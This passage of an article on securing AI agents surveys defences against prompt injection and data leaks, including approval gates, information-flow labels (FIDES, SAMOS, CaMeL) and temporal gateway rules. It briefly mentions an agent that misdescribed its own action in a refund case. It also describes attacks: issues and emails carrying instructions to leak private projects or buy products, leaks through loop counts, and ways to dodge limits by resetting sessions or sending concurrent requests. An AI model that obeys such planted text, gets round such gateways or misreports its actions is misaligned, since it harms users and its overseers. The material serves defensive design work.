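Removing the agent's ability to send data out protects against both. The agent could read tickets and draft replies for an engineer to send. It would also have to lose web search and any other tool whose provider receives its requests. The company keeps much of the benefit, since checking a draft usually takes less time than writing one, but customers have to wait for an engineer.

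The company can also split the work between two agents. The first reads what customers write and returns only a product and a priority, each chosen from a fixed list. The second, which has access to private data, acts on those two values and never receives the customer's text. The lists must be fixed because, as the ServiceNow case shows, an agent that can pass free text to another can also pass on an attacker's instruction.

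A gateway that records earlier calls could allow all tools at the start of a task, then block outgoing messages once the agent has read both private data and untrusted content. But a ticket contains both, so the support agent would again be unable to reply after opening one. A less restrictive rule has to track which data went into each message.

### Human approval

Costello believes that only a human in the loop would fix the ServiceNow problem, and concedes that this would undercut the automation. The protection also depends on how carefully people check. The 93% approval rate that Parkinson and colleagues cite suggests that many users approve almost automatically, but it could also mean that most requests were harmless.

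Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests would leak data and that a reviewer rejects 70. A careful reviewer might stop all 10, while one who rejects requests at random would stop fewer than one on average. The approval rate would be 93% in both cases. A company can tell which kind of reviewer it has by adding test requests that the reviewer should reject and counting how many get approved.

Asking fewer questions should help people to pay attention. In Fu and Fu's tests, the program held about a fifth of all values for confirmation. The researchers simulated three kinds of user on the ordinary tasks:

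| Simulated user | Task success | Share of all values approved |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 97.1% | 19.4% |
| Approves at most one value | 97.1% | 11.4% |
| Approves nothing | 92.9% | 0% |

Most of the confirmations were therefore unnecessary for the task, and the program could have withheld many of those values without asking. The simulation did not account for real users, who may misunderstand a question or get tired of answering. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues propose studying how users make these decisions and automating some of them. Automation would reduce prompts, but a system that learned from hasty approvals might repeat them.

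A request that only asks "Allow the agent to send an email?" gives the reviewer nothing to judge. The gateway should show the recipient, the exact text and, if it can, the source of any private data. It should take these from the tool call itself, because the agent's description may be wrong, as it was in the refund case.

For the support desk, the gateway could send standard replies without review and hold any reply that contains the agent's own text. An engineer would then see the sentence about the bakery's payroll next to the second customer's name and have a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

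## Tracking data from one call to the next

A gateway can compare what the support agent has read with who will receive its message, instead of blocking every reply once the agent has opened a ticket. Information-flow control makes this possible by labeling data and copying the labels to anything derived from it.

### Sensitivity and trust labels

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives each piece of data two labels. The sensitivity label lists the people who may read the data. The trust label records whether an outsider could have written or changed it. The user's own instruction starts out trusted and readable by everyone.

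When the agent combines data, the stricter label wins. If *R*(*x*) is the set of people who may read *x*, then for anything derived from *x* and *y*,

*R*(*x* and *y*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*).

If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. The summary is trusted only if both documents are.

Two rules then use these labels to judge calls:

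- The agent may send data only if every recipient is among its permitted readers.
- The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted text influenced the decision.

The rule on readers doesn't prevent prompt injection, but it limits the damage because the data can reach only people who are already allowed to read it.

### From a private note to a blocked reply

Suppose the company now lets the support agent read the private notes so it can write summaries for engineers. The table shows how the labels on the agent's context change during one task.

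| Step | Who may read the result | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer asks for a summary and a reply to the customer | Everyone | Yes |
| The agent opens the customer's description | Engineers and this customer | No |
| The agent opens the private notes | Engineers | No |

The agent can post its summary in the engineers' channel, because everyone there is a permitted reader. If it then tries to reply to the customer, the gateway refuses the call because the customer is not a permitted reader. The agent could have sent a reply before it opened the notes.

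The same rule would have stopped the reply about the bakery chain's payroll. Engineers and the bakery may read the bakery's ticket, and engineers and the second customer may read the second customer's ticket, so only engineers may read a text based on both. The rule works even if the agent paraphrases, because the gateway doesn't have to recognise any words from the bakery's ticket.

### Why labels spread

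The gateway would also block a reply that said only "please restart the program". It sees the agent's calls and the responses, but not which parts of the context shaped the model's text, so to be safe it must treat everything the agent writes as depending on everything it has read. As the agent reads more, fewer people are allowed to receive its output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the end result label explosion, where every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

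Costa and colleagues measured how tracking data affects task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. They ran GPT-4o without checks, with labels on the whole context, and in their own system, FIDES, which keeps some data out of the context. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | No checks | Whole context labelled | FIDES |
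|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Labelling the whole context did no harm on the travel tasks because the policy let many travel tools run after the agent had read untrusted text. FIDES did worse there because GPT-4o had trouble using the hidden data. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, so some of this shortfall should shrink as models improve.

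One way to limit the spread of labels is to estimate which inputs affected an output and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) does this. In its test, a policy on untrusted data still blocked all 34 calls that would have carried out an attack. This is good evidence that the method works, but it isn't a guarantee, because the method kept the labels for not quite all of the attack-related pairs of inputs and outputs.

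The alternative is to run the agent inside a program whose structure shows what each value depends on. CaMeL takes this approach, which changes how the agent works, whereas SAMOS labels whole sessions at the gateway.

### SAMOS: labels on tools

*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes SAMOS, a gateway for Model Context Protocol calls. Each tool's developer or the company's administrator separately labels the data the tool reads and the places it writes to as "high" or "low" confidentiality. The gateway keeps a confidentiality level for the session and updates it after each call.

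The test case is an attack on GitHub's MCP server. A user asks an agent to deal with the open issues in a public project. One issue contains an instruction to read all the user's projects, including private ones, and add personal information to the public project's front page. When the agent reads the issues, SAMOS marks the session as low. When the agent tries to read a private project, SAMOS blocks the request because the session already contains public text.

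Under the reader rule, the gateway would instead allow the private read and block the later public write. Blocking the read keeps the secret out of the agent's context, but it also prevents harmless work, such as comparing a public bug report with private code. At the support desk, with the read blocked, an agent that had read a customer's description could not open the notes, even to summarise them for an engineer.

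A single label for a whole tool is also too coarse when the tool returns both public and private data, as GitHub's file-reading tool does. Ntousakis suggests either having the tool return a label with each file or splitting it in two. The support desk would have to do the same with its tool for opening tickets.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, prevents untrusted text from influencing the plan. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design, which works as follows:

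1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program that makes the necessary tool calls.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores the results in variables.
3. If the program needs something from untrusted text, such as a name in an email, a second model extracts it. This model has no tools.
4. The interpreter attaches a record of its sources and permitted readers to every value, and works out the labels of new values from the old ones.
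5. Before each tool call, a policy function for that tool checks the arguments and their labels, and allows or denies the call.

For the support desk, the program could open a ticket, have the second model draft a reply from the description alone, and send it to the customer. It could use the notes in a separate summary for engineers. The program shows that the reply doesn't depend on the notes, so the interpreter can let the program send it.

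An instruction hidden in the description could not add a tool call or open another customer's ticket, but it could still spoil the draft or change a value that the second model extracts. For example, if the program looks for Bob's email address in a chat channel, an attacker could post a false one. The address would carry an "untrusted" label, and a policy could block anything from being sent to it.

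A company can't get these benefits by adding a gateway to an existing agent, because the agent has to run inside CaMeL's interpreter. The planning model must also foresee what the task will require. That is fairly easy on AgentDojo, where the average plan has 4.9 tool calls. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for operating a computer through its screen averaged 41.1 calls and 39.7 branches.

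FIDES is more flexible. Its planner can read a variable's contents, but the context then takes on that variable's labels. The planner can also query an isolated model that must choose from a fixed set of answers. A yes-or-no answer limits the influence of untrusted text to at most one bit, which a policy may allow. The support agent could set a ticket's priority this way.

### Data-flow policies

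*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, September 2026) uses rules about individual records instead of general labels. It builds on *Data Flow Control* (2026), which lets a database owner restrict which records may contribute to a query's answer.

The system keeps a table of inputs and a table of outputs for every tool. It treats each new call as a proposed row in one of these tables and checks the row before the tool runs. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the same T-shirt again, and an advertisement in an email contains an instruction to buy diet pills. The policy requires the product number in the call to match a T-shirt in the user's order history. The number for the diet pills appears only in the email, so the system blocks the purchase.

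It then shows the agent which rule failed and which tables contain acceptable values. The agent must respond with a database query that selects the product from one of those tables. This makes the dependency explicit when it matters, and the agent doesn't need to plan the whole task in advance.

This works well for values that the agent copies exactly, such as product and account numbers, but less well for free text. For example, one policy prevents an agent from giving out a patient's social security number unless the user asked about that patient. The policy searches the answer for the number, so it wouldn't detect a description of another patient's illness. A policy can use a language model to judge such text, but the result then depends on that model.

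### How the designs performed

| Design | Who writes the labels or rules | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMOS | Tool developers or administrators | None in one case study | No figures |
| CaMeL, on AgentDojo | The interpreter attaches labels, and staff write a policy for each tool | 0% | 30% or 67%, depending on the source |
| Data-flow policies, on AgentDyn | A language model drafts the rules, and people check them | 0% | 61% |

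*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) cites a figure of 67% for CaMeL. *AgentSys* (2026) reports 30%, along with the highest token use of any defence it tested, 6.09 million. *AgentSys* presents a competing defence, and the choice of models probably also matters. Neither figure predicts how CaMeL would do on a company's own tasks.

Summers and colleagues compared their system with nine other defences on AgentDyn, a harder successor to AgentDojo, using the model Qwen3 235B. CaMeL and five others stopped most attacks but completed few tasks, while the remaining three completed more tasks but let many attacks through. With their data-flow policies, the agent completed 6.5 percentage points more tasks than it did with no defence. This gain depended on the system explaining violations. Completion fell by 36.2 points when the system ended the task at the first violation, and by 10.5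 points when it gave only a generic warning.

Across four benchmarks, the policies reduced attack success from 30–74% to 0.2–14%. These results are probably optimistic, because the researchers wrote or checked the policies using the benchmarks' safety requirements, whereas a company has to write its policies without knowing what the attack will be. Overly strict policies also made one model, Kimi K2.5, complete fewer AgentDojo tasks.

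*Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports that checking data-flow rules caused almost no slowdown on five database systems. Storing the full history of every answer could have made queries more than 10,000 times slower, so the software builds the check into the query instead. The reported slowdown covers the database work but not the extra model calls when an agent has to try again.

Labels can also reduce the number of approvals people have to give. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, compared four agents on AgentDojo, all using the model o3-mini. Their own agent, Prudentia, is a version of FIDES that takes the rules into account when planning.

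| Agent | Approvals needed on completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Whole context labelled | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | about 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia can also ask the user to approve a piece of untrusted text as trusted. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. The user has to read the email carefully, though, because the agent will then trust everything in it.

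### Rules over event history

A gateway can enforce some useful rules without labels by keeping a record of earlier calls. Amazon Web Services (AWS) made the policy feature of its AgentCore gateway generally available in March 2026. The feature's rules use Cedar, which evaluates one request at a time. InfoQ (2026) describes an extension called Dogwood that adds conditions on earlier events.

AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives examples for an agent that can transfer money:

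- **Cumulative limit:** the gateway refuses a transfer that would bring the total for the past five minutes to 3,000 or more. Two transfers of 1,000 go through, and a third does not.
- **Forbidden combination:** once the agent has requested a transfer, it can't read the transaction history for two minutes, and the reverse.
- **Single-use approval:** each approval covers one transfer, after which the agent needs a new one.
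- **Matching values:** the agent can send money only to an account that an earlier lookup returned.

The support desk could use such a rule to block replies to customers after the agent has opened private notes. This is a simple form of the label on the whole context, and it also blocks harmless replies. It is most practical for an agent that rarely needs both tools in one task.

Some rules require the agent to do something later, such as "resolve or escalate every incident ticket before finishing". A gateway that has a record of only past calls can't establish whether the agent will still do so. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore check CaMeL's program before it runs. Their software explores the possible paths through the program and, if one breaks a rule, sends that path to the planning model to repair the plan. The software simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

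### A reliable record of identity and order

These rules depend on a complete history of earlier calls. In AWS's product, the caller supplies the session number, and a new session starts with an empty history. AWS warns that a caller can reset a limit by starting a new session. The company should therefore have the platform that runs the agent, rather than the agent itself, choose the number. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, each condition can also cover only the past 24 hours, so a rule about private notes lapses after a day even if the agent still has the notes in its context.

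Simultaneous requests can also defeat a spending limit. Suppose an agent may spend $2,000 and has already spent $1,500. If it requests two payments of $400 at once, and the gateway checks both against the $1,500 total, it will approve both and the agent will have spent $2,300. Millstone and colleagues require the gateway to make such decisions one at a time, using a single committed history. The public version of their gateway has no rules of this kind, though Redpanda's production version does.

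A similar gap can open after a read. AWS records a tool's response shortly after the call finishes, so a quick second call may arrive before the response is recorded. A rule that forbids a combination of calls should therefore check for the earlier request, which the gateway records when it authorises the call.

When several agents share a task, the history of earlier calls has to be passed along with the work. AWS passes the necessary token between its own components, but a company that puts other software between them has to forward the token. Labels also have to be passed along with the data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents and keeps each value's sources and permissions attached when one agent passes it to another. If an agent sent the value as ordinary text, the next agent would receive it without labels.

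### What labels do not catch

An agent can reveal a secret through what it decides to do. Suppose a program checks whether the notes mention a vulnerability and, if they do, sends the customer the fixed message "we need more time". The message contains nothing from the notes, so it has no sensitive label, but a customer who knows the program can infer that the notes mention a vulnerability. In Tallam and Miller's example, the secret is a number and a loop contacts a website that many times, so anyone with the website's logs can learn the number by counting the requests.

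The remedy is to include the label of the condition. If the program makes a call with inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ only when condition *c* holds, then

*R*(call) = *R*(*c*) ∩ *R*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *R*(*x*ₙ).

*SPA* (2026) uses a rule of this form, and so does CaMeL's strict mode. The gateway would then block the message to the customer. However, labels again spread, to every call that depends on a sensitive decision. The rule must also cover errors, because a program that stops when it reads a certain secret reveals it by making no further calls.

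Timing is harder to control. According to *PolicySniff* (2026), CaMeL's interpreter gives programs no access to a clock, which prevents one attack. An outsider can still time the agent's messages.

Other leaks happen because the policy deliberately allows data out. The rule Costa and colleagues suggest for sending tools can allow a message to someone outside the permitted readers if the user's trusted request led to it, so if a user asks the agent to forward the wrong file, the file will be sent. Small releases can also add up. If a policy accepts yes-or-no answers about the notes because each carries only one bit, the gateway needs a limit on the total number of bits released, much like a privacy budget.

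Labels can be wrong. In the AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. That labeling allowed a clear test of the mechanism, which stopped every attack that broke the policy, but a real company has no list of the attacks it will face. Sensitivity is also hard to label. A sensible first guess is that everyone on an email may read what it contains, but the email may quote a contract that some of them should not have seen.

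The gateway can label only data that passes through it, which excludes what the model learned in training and what a user pasted into the conversation. If an agent saves a private note in a memory file that the gateway doesn't control and reads it the next day, the note comes back without its label.

### Why partial control can still be worthwhile

Costa and colleagues accept that FIDES does not provide noninterference. They aim for a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which prevents data from flowing directly to the wrong place but allows an observer to learn something from the agent's choice of calls. They argue that full noninterference would in practice forbid any publicly visible action after a private read. Web browsers and phone-security tools have made the same compromise.

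The argument is convincing for large secrets, because a free-text reply can carry a whole private note, while ten visible yes-or-no decisions can carry at most ten bits of it. The argument is weaker for a one-bit secret, such as whether a ticket involves a vulnerability.

Explicit releases are also easier to review. Any reply might contain anything the agent has read unless the data is labeled. Labels would let the support desk allow three kinds of information into a reply: text from the customer's own ticket, an engineer's public description of a known fault, and a status from a fixed list. An engineer would have to approve anything else, and the company could check its log to see how often approval was needed and whether the three exceptions were still justified.
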